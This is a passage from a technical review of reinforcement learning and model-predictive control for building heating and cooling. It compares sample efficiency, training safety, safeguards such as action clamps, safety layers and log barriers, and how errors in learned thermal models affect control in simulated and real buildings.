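Many such figures also depend on resets, which let training jump to another date or repeat the same period. Gao and Wang's agents could train on a week in April and then one in February. In a 2024 study by another team, agents used 25 to 50 weeks of interaction, all from repeating the same six weeks. Liebeskind and colleagues started each training episode on a random day, so their 34 years of training replayed parts of a single year's weather many times.

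In a real house, an agent that starts in October does not experience spring for six months, and it cannot retry a cold morning it handled badly. Resets therefore give the agent more varied experience than the same number of real weeks would. Counter-Dyna improves on this by training in calendar order, although it still resets the house every week.

### PEARL's three hours

Jeen and Cullen tested PEARL in three simulated buildings for one calendar year. PEARL starts untrained and begins planning after three hours of exploration. They compared it with two SAC agents, one that also started untrained and one that had already trained for ten years in the same simulator. The table gives the year's emissions in tonnes of CO₂, with the share of days outside the comfort range in brackets.

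| Building | Rule-based | SAC, untrained | PEARL | SAC, ten years' practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-use, Athens | 68.09 (2.5%) | 48.80 (0%) | 46.67 (0.6%) | 45.49 (0%) |
| Office, Athens | 9.61 (1.6%) | 11.87 (6.6%) | 10.45 (1.5%) | 8.08 (2.5%) |
| Seminar centre, Denmark | 19.74 (0%) | 20.37 (29.3%) | 20.02 (0%) | 19.75 (0%) |

PEARL cut emissions by 31% in the mixed-use building, but the rule-based controller had lower emissions in the other two buildings. Jeen and colleagues suggest that learning is worthwhile only where the controls are complex enough. In the mixed-use building, the agent could set airflow as well as temperature, and simple rules handle that combination poorly.

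The practised SAC agent had more experience, but its emissions were only 1% to 3% below PEARL's in the mixed-use building and the seminar centre. In the office they were 23% lower. Untrained SAC did surprisingly well in the mixed-use building, with less than 5% more emissions than PEARL and no days outside the range. But it failed badly on comfort in Denmark, so a good result in one building is a poor predictor of results in another.

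The comfort measure is lenient because it counts a day as a failure only when the whole building's average temperature for that day falls outside 19–24 °C. A building with half its rooms at 17 °C and half at 25 °C would pass.

The three hours PEARL spends exploring before it starts planning also understate how much data it needs, because the agent updates its model every day and its good results over the year depended on that later data. In the first version of the study, models that began with anything from one to 72 hours of exploration were about equally accurate by 21 January. In the second version, Jeen and colleagues found that three hours of random setpoint changes left the model no better than an untrained network. When they instead chose the actions about which the ensemble's predictions disagreed most, the model became noticeably better than an untrained one only after 72 hours.

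The two versions of the PEARL paper describe different methods of exploration and planning but report identical emissions, comfort and rewards for PEARL in all three buildings, so it is unclear which method produced these results. The emissions reported for rule-based control in the office rose from 8.98 tonnes in the first version to 9.61 in the second, which makes PEARL look better there by comparison. In both versions, the agent received between 37 and 59 measurements, more than most buildings can supply.

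The best evidence that a controller can start with little data comes from real equipment. In *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*, Lazic and Boutilier (2018) report safe control of a server floor after a few hours of exploration, with better efficiency than the existing controllers. Jeen and Cullen put the saving at about 9% of cooling cost in experiments that lasted a day. A server floor is easier to control than a house because no residents come home, cook or open windows.

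### Why years of records may not be enough

Most large buildings already store years of measurements, but these are of limited use to model-based agents because most come from controllers that hold the temperature steady.

In the single-store model of a house, the temperature changes at a rate that depends on the heat capacity $C$. If the thermostat holds the room at exactly 21 °C, that rate is zero. With all sources of heat combined in $Q$, every record then satisfies

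$$Q = \frac{21 - T_{out}}{R}$$

The heat capacity $C$ has dropped out. Records from a few nights at different outdoor temperatures are enough to find $R$, but even ten years of such records would not be enough to find $C$. Suppose two houses have $R$ = 2 °C/kW, but $C$ is 6.5 kWh/°C in the first and 13 kWh/°C in the second. When it is 1 °C outside, both need 10 kW of heating, so their records are identical. If the heating stops, the first house cools at about 1.5 °C per hour and the second at about 0.8 °C per hour. A planner therefore needs $C$ to predict how quickly a house will cool if the heating is turned off while electricity is expensive.

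Real thermostats let the temperature vary a little, so real records contain slightly more information than this. Control engineers call data informative if any two different models would predict different results for it. *Regression Models for Output Prediction of Thermal Dynamics in Buildings* (2016) shows that data from one room is informative if the room's inputs and disturbances are "persistently exciting" of order $2(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of neighbouring rooms. With three neighbours the order is 10, which a signal made of five sine waves with different frequencies would meet. Changes in weather and occupancy can supply some of this variation, but a heating system that runs on the same timetable every day supplies very little.

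In *BuilDyn*, Koch, Krug and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in one simulated building. They trained one neural network on a year of data from a PI controller set to 22 °C, and another on a year in which the heating repeatedly ramped up to full power and back down. They then used each network to predict how different heating levels would change the room temperature over the next 15 minutes on a freezing February night. The network trained on PI data correctly predicted whether the room would get warmer or cooler in 76% of cases, and the other network did so in 96%. A third network, trained on many buildings under ordinary control, was right in only 54% of cases, close to chance, so more data of the same steady kind did not help.

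Data centres have the same problem. A peer review of the server-floor study, published alongside it by the NeurIPS conference, notes that historical data may even harm control, because a model fitted to steady operation can miss the relationships the controller depends on. The study's own comparison of data from deliberate disturbances with ordinary records also suggests this.

The obvious remedy is to disturb the building on purpose, but *Self-Excitation* (2015) points out that this uses energy, may bother occupants and can wear out equipment. *Building Model Identification during Regular Operation* (2016) did it at weekends in a commercial building with six test zones. Starting at 8 a.m., each zone in turn received full airflow for two hours while its neighbours received the minimum, so testing all six took 12 hours. The owners allowed the temperature to leave the comfort band during the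 tests. Many offices could accept that, but it is harder to arrange in a house or a hospital, where people are present all week.

A model with few parameters needs less varied data. The MPC in the Brussels house worked well with a thermal circuit fitted to two weeks of data collected under a PI controller. The circuit's temperature error was 0.25 K over the next two weeks, but the same PI controller was running then, so the MPC's good control results are better evidence that the circuit could predict the effects of other actions correctly. A large neural network has no built-in physics, so model-based agents that use one probably need deliberate exploration more than an MPC with a thermal circuit does.

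### Are simulated samples free?

Supporters of model-free agents can argue that long training times don't matter because the training happens in simulation. As far as computing goes, they are right. Besides training each agent for 11 minutes, Liebeskind and colleagues ran 28 searches for good training settings, each with 128 trials, three agents per trial and at least 100,000 transitions per agent. That comes to over a billion transitions, or some 30,000 years of simulated data from one house. At the same training speed, it would take about a week on a single graphics processor.

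But the simulator in that study was a faster rewrite of the house test case, and it matched the original to within 0.054 K. No real building comes with a copy that accurate. Jeen and colleagues estimate that an expert can take months to build an accurate EnergyPlus model, and simpler simulators still need measurements from the building for calibration.

An agent trained in a simulator needs only as much building data as the simulator does, which may be days or weeks, so the large advantage of model-based learning mostly disappears. The advantage remains for agents that have to learn in the building itself, where model-based learning needs five weeks instead of 30 and can therefore finish within a single winter.

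How accurate the simulator must be depends on the task. Columbia University's *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* describes a study in which reasonable assumptions about a building were enough to train an agent for basic temperature control. The real building stored more heat than the simulators assumed, but this did no harm. The researchers caution that accuracy may matter more when the aim is to shift energy use to cheaper hours. Load shifting depends directly on heat capacity, which is the hardest quantity to estimate from records of steady operation, so an agent trained entirely in simulation may still need data from deliberately disturbing the real building.

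## Why model-free agents break operating limits, and what safeguards change

An agent that learns in an occupied house exposes the residents to its early mistakes, such as letting the house freeze. Training in a simulator avoids most of these mistakes, but the trained policy can still break limits when conditions differ from those in the simulator. Safeguards exist for both problems, though several have been tested only in simulation.

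### Mistakes while the agent is learning

Suppose an untrained agent randomly sets the heating in the Indiana house to on or off each hour, with equal probability. Over a day of 24 decisions, there is about an 85% chance that the heating stays off for at least three hours in a row. If the house starts such a period at 20 °C and it is −5 °C outside, the indoor temperature falls below 17 °C just after two hours and reaches about 16 °C after three.

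Shorter steps make random switching less likely to overcool the house. With a decision every 15 minutes, an unbroken run of "off" decisions must last nine steps to cool the house below 17 °C, which happens on only about 8% of days. But the compressor would start or stop about 48 times a day, and the agent would learn less from each decision because the temperature would barely change.

Penalizing the agent for cold rooms doesn't prevent the first violations, because the agent learns about the penalty by incurring it. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues note that penalties in the reward don't guarantee that the agent will stay within limits at any individual step.

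Thermal mass makes the penalty harder to learn from. For the first two hours without heat, the agent saves electricity and receives no penalty. The penalty starts in the third hour, after the earlier decisions have caused most of the cooling. If the agent then turns the heating on, the house needs about 13 kW for a full hour to return to 17 °C. During that hour the agent pays for electricity and still receives penalties, so heating scores worse at first than leaving the heat off did. The algorithm needs many episodes to connect the penalty with the decisions that caused it.

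Solinas, Macii and colleagues (2024), in *An online reinforcement learning approach for HVAC control*, trained a DDPG agent from scratch in a simulated five-zone building. In its first year, the agent used 33,319 kWh, compared with 20,056 kWh for the rule-based controller, and the average predicted percentage of dissatisfied occupants (PPD) was 35.9% instead of 26.9%. The agent matched the rule-based controller on comfort only in the second year and came close on energy only in the third. Neither controller could cool the building in summer, which raised both PPD figures.

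### Why training can become unstable

More experience does not always improve an agent. SAC and DDPG train a critic on targets that include the critic's own estimate for the next state, so errors can compound. Suppose four compressor settings all have a true value of −9, and the critic estimates them at −8.1, −8.8, −9.3 and −9.8. The errors average zero, but the policy learns to choose the setting with the highest estimate, −8.1, and that estimate goes into the critic's target for the previous step. With a discount factor of 0.99, an overestimate of 0.05 at every step can build up to about 5.

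In a fast simulator, an agent that overestimates the value of a setting soon tries it, gets a poor result and corrects the estimate. In a real building, each correction takes much longer and may leave occupants uncomfortably cold. SAC reduces this overestimation by using the lower of two critics' estimates, but both critics learn from the same data and can make the same mistake.

Liu (2024), in *Policy Regularization in Model-Free Building Control*, attributes the difficulty to the "deadly triad": learning from another policy's data, approximating values with a neural network, and training on one's own estimates. Liu trained agents on fixed records from a simulated five-zone building under six combinations of climate and weather randomness. Each combination was run with three random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the random draws during training. On a scale where a random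 policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100, the established method TD3+BC averaged −23 when it learned from records of random actions. The standard deviations ranged from 19 to 73 points, partly because scores also fluctuated between the last few evaluations. The rule-based controller scored between 50 and 59 on all six combinations. An owner who trained one such agent could therefore, by chance, get a controller much worse than the existing one.

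Results also varied widely among the 30 PPO agents that Ruiz de Vargas and colleagues trained for ten weeks, without a learned model, in the simulated Brussels house. On average, these agents had lower heating costs in January than agents trained for 50 weeks, but only because many let the indoor temperature leave the comfort band.

Training settings also matter. In Liebeskind and colleagues' work, the policy network could request more than full compressor power, but the program cut such requests back to full power before the critic evaluated them. The critic therefore rated all requests above the maximum equally, which gave the network no reason to reduce them. The settings the team searched for included a small penalty on these requests, added to keep the policy from getting stuck above the maximum.

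A policy can also collapse after an update. The same network weights control every situation, so a change that improves control on mild afternoons may ruin it on cold mornings. PPO's clipping limits this risk but does not remove it. In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, PPO collapsed to an on/off policy that switched the heat pump more often than the baseline, although SAC learned smooth control from the same reward.

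However, SAC is not reliably the safer choice. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) trained SAC and PPO on a simulated group of eight houses in Morocco. At least one zone was outside 20–26 °C in 37.8% of time steps with SAC, 15.4% with PPO and 46.6% with the rule-based baseline, so the baseline was easy to beat. SAC saved 27.6% of the energy and PPO only 2.4%.

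### Why a trained policy can still fail

Freezing the policy after training stops random actions and unstable updates, but it doesn't help the policy handle conditions missing from its training data. The ten-week PPO agents in Brussels had trained only on winter weather. Even the four best, which kept the house comfortable in January, repeatedly broke the comfort band in spring. Unfamiliar weather was only part of the cause, because Counter-Dyna agents with the same ten weeks of real data did well in spring. Their extra training on a learned model seems to have made them less dependent on the particular weeks in that data.

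Occupancy causes similar problems. One zone in the Moroccan simulation held up to eight people in 16 m² and warmed quickly when they were home. Under SAC, its temperature violations totalled 10,713 degree-hours in a year, an average of 1.2 °C across all hours. The agent had trained on this exact occupancy schedule. A real household with guests and irregular hours would be harder to control.

An agent that measures only air temperature can't tell how warm the walls and floors are, which affects how fast the house cools. In the Indiana circuit, they are assumed to be at 20.6 °C. If they had cooled to 18 °C over a weekend away, the unheated house would fall from 20 to 17 °C in about an hour and 40 minutes instead of just over two hours. The air starts at 20 °C in both cases, so a policy that relies on air temperature alone would start heating too late when the walls and floors are colder. Adding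 recent temperatures to the state helps, because a house with cold walls will have been cooler earlier.

Sensor and connection faults are another danger. If a temperature sensor sticks at 22 °C, the agent may not heat a room that is getting cold. A thermostat would make the same mistake, but a neural network can also respond strangely to combinations of readings that never occurred in training. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that a neural network still produces an output for a physically impossible state, whereas an optimiser can report that it found no solution. If the connection fails, the outcome depends on whether the equipment holds the last command or returns to its own schedule.

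Continued learning can help an agent adapt, but it also brings back the instability of training. Liu pretrained four agents on a rule-based controller's records from a simulated data centre, then let them learn online. Liu's own method reached a score of 100, about the level of an expert policy. The other three finished at 14, −40 and −78 because they could not adapt as the data drifted away from the original records.

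### Starting from the existing controller

The simplest way to avoid a bad first month is to start by imitating the existing controller, as Gnu-RL and Ibex-RL do. Solinas and colleagues trained their DDPG agent on a year of the rule-based controller's actions and the results of those actions, then let it control the simulated building and continue learning.

With this preparation, the agent used 13,033 kWh in its first year, 35% less than the rules and 61% less than the unprepared agent. The average predicted percentage of dissatisfied occupants (PPD) was 29.4%, below the unprepared agent's 35.9% but above the rules' 26.9%. Comfort was slightly worse than under the rules in the first month of heating and improved from the second month. These results are from simulation only.

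A policy trained by imitation learns only from records of situations that the old controller reached, so a small error can take it into a situation where it has no example to follow. Imitation also offers no protection once the agent starts exploring.

Liu's RUBICON method uses the rules throughout training. At each update, the critic estimates the average value of the rules' actions and of the actions of the policy that generated the records, and RUBICON pulls the new policy towards whichever scores higher. In the six simulated tasks where TD3+BC averaged −23, RUBICON averaged 67, slightly above the rules' own score, and its standard deviations never exceeded 21 points.

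Its success depended on good rules. When Liu made the rules change setpoints by five times as much at each step, the average score fell to 40. When random actions replaced the rules, the score was −23 again. This safeguard therefore gives the least protection to buildings with poor controls, which have the most to gain from a new controller.

### Learning from logged data

Batch learning, also called offline learning, trains the policy entirely on stored records, so the agent doesn't need to explore in the building. An ordinary off-policy algorithm such as DDPG can also train on old records, but it tends to choose actions that the records don't contain. If the heating was never off at six on a cold morning, the critic's estimate of the value of switching it off is a guess. If that estimate is too high, the policy can learn to switch the heating off, and no new experience corrects the error.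 *Experimental evaluation of offline reinforcement learning for HVAC control in buildings* (2024) confirmed in two building environments that algorithms designed for fixed data are necessary.

Liu, Balaji and colleagues, in *Safe HVAC Control via Batch Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach in a real university building. They started from batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which chooses an action in three steps:

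1. One network proposes several actions similar to those in the records for the current situation.
2. A second network adjusts each proposal slightly, by at most 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. The critics estimate the value of each adjusted action, and the controller carries out the best.

BCQ would copy the old controller if it used one proposal and no adjustment, and would behave like ordinary Q-learning if it used many proposals and large adjustments. The team's version, BCM, also discourages large changes from one policy update to the next.

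The records covered 15 rooms on three floors over a year. In autumn 2021, each method controlled the temperature and airflow setpoints in three rooms for about a week. The team compared energy use with that of past weeks with similar outdoor temperatures. In the table, discomfort is the average distance of the predicted mean vote from neutral.

| Controller | Energy (rules = 1) | Discomfort (0 = neutral) |
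|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| BCM | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| BCQ | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| PQL | 1.10 | 0.61 |
| BEAR | 1.81 | 0.62 |

BCM cut energy use by 16.7%, a promising result for a model-free agent that was never trained in a physics simulator. Its predicted discomfort was almost twice that of the rules but stayed within the usual limit of 0.5 on average. The two weaker methods, PQL and BEAR, used more energy than the rules and exceeded that limit. The comfort figures are rough because the model that predicted the votes had a typical error of about one point.

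The team had first compared the methods in a simulator fitted to the building's data, where PQL ranked first and BEAR second, ahead of BCQ and BCM. The order reversed in the real building, so an owner who chose a method based on the simulation would have picked one of the two that wasted energy.

In further tests, training on a full year of records worked better than training on the same season alone, and a thousandth of the data was hardly enough to match the average performance in the records. In rooms with no records of their own, the controller's performance rose and fell with the outdoor temperature because it had not learned to compensate for the weather there.

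Batch learning also relies on the reward to enforce operating limits. In a separate test in June 2021, Liu penalised airflow below 10 litres per second per person, and BCQ used 24% less energy than rule-based control. The agent set airflow directly, so a fixed minimum would have been a simpler and stronger safeguard than a penalty.

### Testing a policy before it runs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from the old controller's records alone. One standard method gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would choose more often than the old controller did. This requires that the old controller sometimes took those actions, but most building controllers always respond the same way to the same conditions. If the rules always start the heating at six o'clock, the records contain no examples of waiting until seven.

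For this reason, *Towards Off-policy Evaluation as a Prerequisite for Real-world Reinforcement Learning* fits an approximate model of the building to the records and runs the new policy on it. The method also repeats the estimate on resampled data to measure its uncertainty. In simulation, it estimated the energy costs of ten policies with an average error of 1.84%, and their comfort costs, which matter most to the occupants, with an error of 14.1%. All ten policies had learned by imitation, so they probably stayed close to the recorded behaviour. Policies that depart from that behaviour most need checking, but they would be harder to evaluate.

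Ziadi and colleagues attempted something stronger, a mathematical certificate that a trained policy never leaves the comfort band. The method starts from recorded situations in which the next temperature was well inside the band. It then calculates how different the next temperature could be in a nearby situation by adding up four effects:

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i\,d_i = 0.372 + 0.277 + 0.332 + 0.016 = 0.997\,^{\circ}\text{C}$$

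Each $d_i$ is a distance to the nearest recorded situation, and each sensitivity $s_i$ is the most the next temperature could change per unit of that distance. In order, the four terms cover differences in zone temperatures, differences in other readings, the policy's reaction to a different situation, and outside disturbances. If every recorded next temperature is at least 0.997 °C inside the 20–26 °C band, the certificate guarantees that the next temperature in similar situations will also stay inside the band.

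The guarantee is weaker than it appears. The team estimated the building's sensitivities from the largest effects in the data, but the records may be missing a larger effect. The team calculated the distances from gaps between neighbouring records. If half the records were close to 21 °C and half close to 25 °C, these gaps would be tiny even though no records covered the temperatures in between. The paper also supports the main condition by showing that all temperatures stayed within 20–26 °C, but the condition requires about 21–25 °C.

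The certified policy was a retrained PPO agent whose reward gave 99% of the weight to comfort. The 27.6% energy saving came from SAC, which received no certificate. Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate's reliability depends on the estimated sensitivities and the conditions they cover, and they have not yet tested it in a real building.

### Blocking unsafe actions

An action clamp replaces any action outside a fixed range with the nearest allowed value. If the agent outputs a fan speed of 120% or a setpoint of 12 °C, the equipment receives 100% or 17 °C. Clamps work from the first minute, whatever the agent has learned, and an engineer can check them by reading a few lines of code.

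*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes two clamps in the occupied Indiana house, the 17 °C floor on setpoints and the limits in the thermostat's firmware. Both controllers used a model, but the floor would work equally well with SAC. But the floor limits the setpoint rather than the temperature. At −5 °C outside, the house needs about 7.4 kW of heat to stay at 17 °C. If the heat pump could deliver only 6 kW, the house would get colder than 17 °C whatever the floor was set to.

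A safety layer goes further by checking the likely result of an action. Some layers replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one, and others remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses. *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions* (Ceusters, Camargo and colleagues, 2023) starts from limits that engineers can write as equations in advance. This approach suits rules such as a maximum total power draw, where the result follows directly from the action.

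For other limits, the layer has to predict the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes BCOOLER, an agent that chose setpoints for the cooling systems of two real commercial buildings after training offline. It could take an action only if

$$\text{prediction} + k \times \text{uncertainty} \le \text{limit}$$

The prediction is for the quantity being limited, and a larger $k$ makes the layer more cautious. Suppose chilled water must stay below 7.5 °C and $k$ is 2. If an action is predicted to give 7.2 °C with an uncertainty of 0.3 °C, the layer counts it as 7.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 7.8 °C and removes it. An action predicted to give 6.9 °C with an uncertainty of 0.2 °C counts as 7.3 °C and passes.

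If no action passed, BCOOLER handed control back to the building's conventional rules. This fallback is easy to add because the old controller is usually still in place. The handover must happen early enough for the rules to return the building to its operating limits, which can take hours if the building responds slowly. Switching to the rules also does not fix a broken sensor that they depend on too.

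Safety layers can also interfere with learning. If the agent requests heating "off" and the layer substitutes "on", the program must record "on" as the action. Otherwise the critic learns that switching the heating off warms the house. Even with correct records, the agent may keep requesting blocked actions because it has no data on their results.

### Log barriers

A log barrier changes the training objective so that the policy meets growing resistance as it approaches a limit. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) maximises

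$$B(\theta) = V_0(\theta) + \eta \sum_i \log V_i(\theta)$$

where $V_0$ is the policy's expected return, $V_i$ is its expected margin below limit $i$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the barrier. Suppose the owner allows 6 K h of discomfort in two weeks. A policy that expects 2 K h has a margin of 4, and losing a little of that margin costs $\eta/4$ per kelvin-hour. At a margin of 0.1 K h, the cost is $10\,\eta$ per kelvin-hour, forty times as much. An ordinary penalty of the kind in the reward has no effect until the temperature leaves the band.

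The barrier keeps the policy inside the limits only if the policy starts there and changes in small enough steps. One large update can carry it past the barrier, where the logarithm is undefined, while very small updates make learning slow. The program must also estimate the margin from experience, and two weeks of operation in a real house give only one noisy measurement of it. Like a multiplier, the barrier limits only an average.

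In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, Zhang et al. use a smoother curve that also guides the policy back after it has broken a limit. They train two critics to predict violations and use the larger prediction, so that the policy is trained on the worse outcome. SAC does the same for rewards by using the smaller of two predictions. Researchers have applied a log-barrier version of SAC to heat pumps, but only in simulation.

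### Is a safeguarded agent as safe as a planner?

Whether these safeguards make model-free agents as safe as a planner depends on what information about the building each one requires.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Records from a competent controller | Simulation for model-free agents; a real house for the model-based Ibex-RL |
| Batch learning | Varied records from the same rooms | A real building, about a week per room |
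| Off-policy evaluation | An approximate model of the building | Simulation |
| Certificate | Limits on how fast temperatures can change | Simulation |
| Fixed clamp | A safe range for each action | A real house |
| Predictive safety layer | Predictions of each action's result | Two real commercial buildings |
| Log barrier | An estimate of average violations | Simulation |
| Fallback to rules | A working conventional controller | Two real commercial buildings |

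A few lines of code can enforce limits on the equipment's own settings, such as a maximum fan speed or a minimum wait before restarting a compressor. Enforcing these limits doesn't require predicting room temperature, and the code works equally well with SAC, PPO or MPC.

Room temperature is different because whether an action is safe depends on how the building responds. In the Indiana house, when it is −5 °C outside, switching the heating off for an hour is safe only if the room is above about 18.3 °C. When it is 5 °C outside, 17.4 °C is enough. A safety layer that adjusts its threshold to the weather contains a model of the house, even if the agent itself is model-free. An engineer could instead forbid switching the heating off whenever the room is below 18.3 °C, which would be simpler but would waste energy on milder days.

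Even with a good model, a layer that checks only one hour ahead can act too late. If the heat pump can supply only 6 kW on a night at −5 °C, the house will eventually fall below 17 °C even at full power. The best response is to warm the house while it is still milder outside. A planner looking 24 hours ahead can find that plan, but a one-hour check would not detect the problem until it was too late to keep the house above 17 °C.

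A model-free agent can still learn to preheat from experience, and a predictive safety layer may make it safe enough for many buildings. But the agent then relies largely on a model to prevent cold rooms, so it loses part of the advantage of not needing one. Both the safety layer and the planner depend on an accurate model. If the model overestimates the heat pump's output or underestimates heat loss, either one will allow actions that leave people cold.

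## What happens when the learned model is wrong

No model of a building is exact, partly because sensors miss much of the heat stored in the structure and, according to *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026), much of the heat in the building's water loops.

### One house, two winters, two models

Two reasonable models of the same building can disagree widely, as they did for the Indiana house. Mulayim and colleagues fitted the same thermal circuit to it twice. They fitted the MPC's model to data from November and December 2022, when the occupants lowered the thermostat every night. Ibex-RL's model was fitted to data from November 2023, when the setpoint was mostly constant, and was the one it started with when it later ran in the house for a month.

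| Fitted value | 2022 records | 2023 records |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to the walls and floors, $R_m$ (°C/kW) | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Resistance to outdoors, $R_{out}$ (°C/kW) | 2.04 | 1.07 |
| Heat capacity, $C$ (kWh/°C) | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Wall and floor temperature, $T_m$ (°C) | 20.6 | 26.25 |

The team calls the two sets of values similar, but they imply very different heating needs. When the indoor temperature is steady, the circuit equation becomes

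$$Q = \frac{T - T_{out}}{R_{out}} - \frac{T_m - T}{R_m}$$

The 2022 model predicts that holding 20 °C indoors when it is −5 °C outside, with no heat from sunshine, people or appliances, takes 12.3 − 0.6, or about 11.7 kW. The 2023 model predicts 23.4 − 5.8, or about 17.5 kW, which is 50% more.

At about 8 °C outside, both models predict a heating demand of 5.3 kW. Records from mild weather may therefore fit either model, and the difference appears only in colder weather. The 2023 model also assumes that the walls and floors stay at 26 °C, so they add heat to the rooms. This probably makes up for heat from people and appliances, since the model has no separate term for it.

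Nobody knows which model is closer to the truth, but suppose the house behaves like the 2023 model and the planner uses the 2022 one. The planner predicts that the house will cool from 20 °C to 17.1 °C in two hours without heating, so it may schedule a two-hour pause while electricity is expensive. The house would instead fall to 17.0 °C in the first hour and 14.9 °C by the end of the second.

If the learned model instead overestimates how much heat the house needs, the planner wastes energy. It supplies 17.5 kW when the house needs 11.7 kW, which warms the rooms from 20 to 20.8 °C in an hour and would eventually bring them to about 24 °C. It also rules out the two-hour heating pause, although the house could have stayed above 17 °C.

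### Errors that build up over a long prediction

A model predicts a whole day by using each prediction as the starting point for the next, so it carries its errors forward. *Uncertainty-Aware Flexibility of Buildings* (2025) works this out for a linear model and concludes that the inaccuracy matters over long horizons. For a single temperature, the error after $k$ steps is

$$e_k = v_k + a\,v_{k-1} + a^2\,v_{k-2} + \cdots + a^{k-1}\,v_1$$

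where $v_j$ is the new error at step $j$ and $a$ is the share of an error that remains one step later. In the 2022 circuit, $a$ is 0.80 for a one-hour step. If the model is 0.1 °C too warm every hour, its prediction is 0.37 °C too warm after six hours and 0.5 °C too warm after a day. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C partly cancel and grow to only about 0.17 °C. A small but consistent bias therefore does more harm than larger random errors.

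The error levels off because a house gradually loses any extra heat. An ordinary neural network doesn't have this property built in, so its predictions can drift into conditions missing from its training data, where the next error may be even larger.

MB²C, the ensemble controller for the simulated five-zone office, worked best when it planned 20 steps, or five hours, ahead. Ding and colleagues attribute the worse results of longer plans to accumulated prediction errors. Part of the decline may have come from the search for a good plan, since a plan twice as long has twice as many setpoints to choose.

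Planning again after each measurement helps, but it does not remove a consistent error. Suppose again that the house behaves like the 2023 model, and that a planner with the 2022 model tries to hold 20 °C. If the planner supplied a constant 11.7 kW without measuring the temperature, the house would settle at about 16.9 °C. If it measured the temperature every hour and chose the heat that its model predicts will restore 20 °C, the house would settle at about 19.2 °C, because it would still underestimate the next hour's heat losses each time. Engineers can correct this by adding the recent average error to each new prediction. In the real house, the controllers sent temperature setpoints, so the heat pump's own control would have made up some of the shortfall.

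### Planners favour the model's mistakes

A planner chooses the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to choose plans whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose ten plans would each actually cost $5, and the model's cost estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of $1. On average, the lowest estimate will be about $3.50. With a thousand plans, it will be about $1.80, although the actual cost is still $5. Searching more plans can therefore make a planner more vulnerable to errors in the model.

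This matters most for unfamiliar actions, where Counter-Dyna's temperature errors were roughly ten times larger. The worst case is a model that gets the direction of an effect wrong. Di Natale, Lian and colleagues (2022) warn in *Lessons Learned from Data-Driven Building Control Experiments* that both MPC and reinforcement learning can exploit such a flaw. For example, if a model predicts that heating cools the room, a planner will switch the heating off to warm it.

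Ordinary records can produce this mistake because a thermostat runs the cooling when a room is hot, so the records associate cooling with high temperatures. *ThermoForce* (Wang, 2026) tested several models on pairs of simulations with the same weather but different setpoints, which isolated the effect of the control action. The table gives typical errors in °C and how often each model predicted the correct direction of the effect.

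| Model | City | Forecast error | Error in the action's effect | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting model that ignores control | Chicago (heating) | 0.82 | 1.44 | 0% |
| Thermal circuit fitted to ordinary records | Chicago (heating) | 0.76 | 1.36 | 93% |
| ThermoForce | Chicago (heating) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 85% |
| Forecasting model that ignores control | Phoenix (cooling) | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0% |
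| Thermal circuit fitted to ordinary records | Phoenix (cooling) | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1% |
| ThermoForce | Phoenix (cooling) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 95% |

The results support a weaker claim than Wang's conclusion that a model can forecast well and still get the effect of cooling backwards. The circuit had the best forecasts in Chicago, where it usually got the direction of the effect right but the size wrong. It got the direction wrong in Phoenix, where its forecasts were also the worst. Its error in estimating the effect there matched that of a model that ignores control, so it probably predicted almost no effect rather than a strong one in the wrong direction. A planner using it would still have little reason to run the cooling on a hot day.

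### Building the correct direction into the model

Physically consistent neural networks prevent this error because their structure ensures that, whatever they learn in training, more heating can only raise the predicted temperature and more cooling can only lower it. Di Natale and colleagues used such networks as the simulator for a model-free agent, which could otherwise have learned to exploit a reversed effect.

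ThermoForce gives a similar guarantee in a form that is easy to write down. A large pretrained forecasting model predicts what the temperature would do without HVAC, and a small second model adds the effect $F$ of the equipment:

$$F_{t+1} = a\,F_t + g\,m(x_t)\,u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the heating or cooling level, from zero to one. The formula for $a$ keeps it between zero and one, so old effects fade. The gain $g$ is always positive for heating and negative for cooling. A small neural network computes $m(x_t)$ from the weather and the state of the room, but $m(x_t)$ must stay between 0.25 and 1.75, so training can change the size of the heating or cooling effect but not its direction.

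In three two-week BOPTEST periods, an MPC using this model reduced discomfort by 33% to 84% compared with the built-in controller and used less energy. The second model has only 195 trainable parameters, and Wang reports that one to three days of deliberate changes in control are enough to fit it. However, this fitting method compares two runs with identical weather and occupancy, which only a simulator can provide. Wang also describes a method for ordinary records that first fits the model to periods when the equipment is off, then estimates the effect of switching it on.

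Networks with built-in physics can need very different amounts of data. Di Natale and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 100,000 measurements, although they think fewer might have been enough. *Physics-constrained Deep Learning of Multi-zone Building Thermal Dynamics* (2020) modelled 20 zones of a commercial building in Washington State using 30 days of records, only a third of which were used for training.

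Predicting the correct direction of temperature changes is not enough for good control. Both Indiana models predict that heating warms the house and cold weather cools it, but their estimates of how much heat the house needs differ by 50%.

### Limits that hold only in the plan

A planner applies its limits to predicted temperatures, so a hard limit in the plan may not protect the occupants if the predictions are wrong. Suppose the Indiana house must stay at 20 °C and its equipment can supply at most 15 kW. With the 2022 model, the planner finds a valid plan at −5 °C outside, because the model predicts that the house needs only 11.7 kW. If the house behaves like the 2023 model, even full power cannot keep it at 19 °C.

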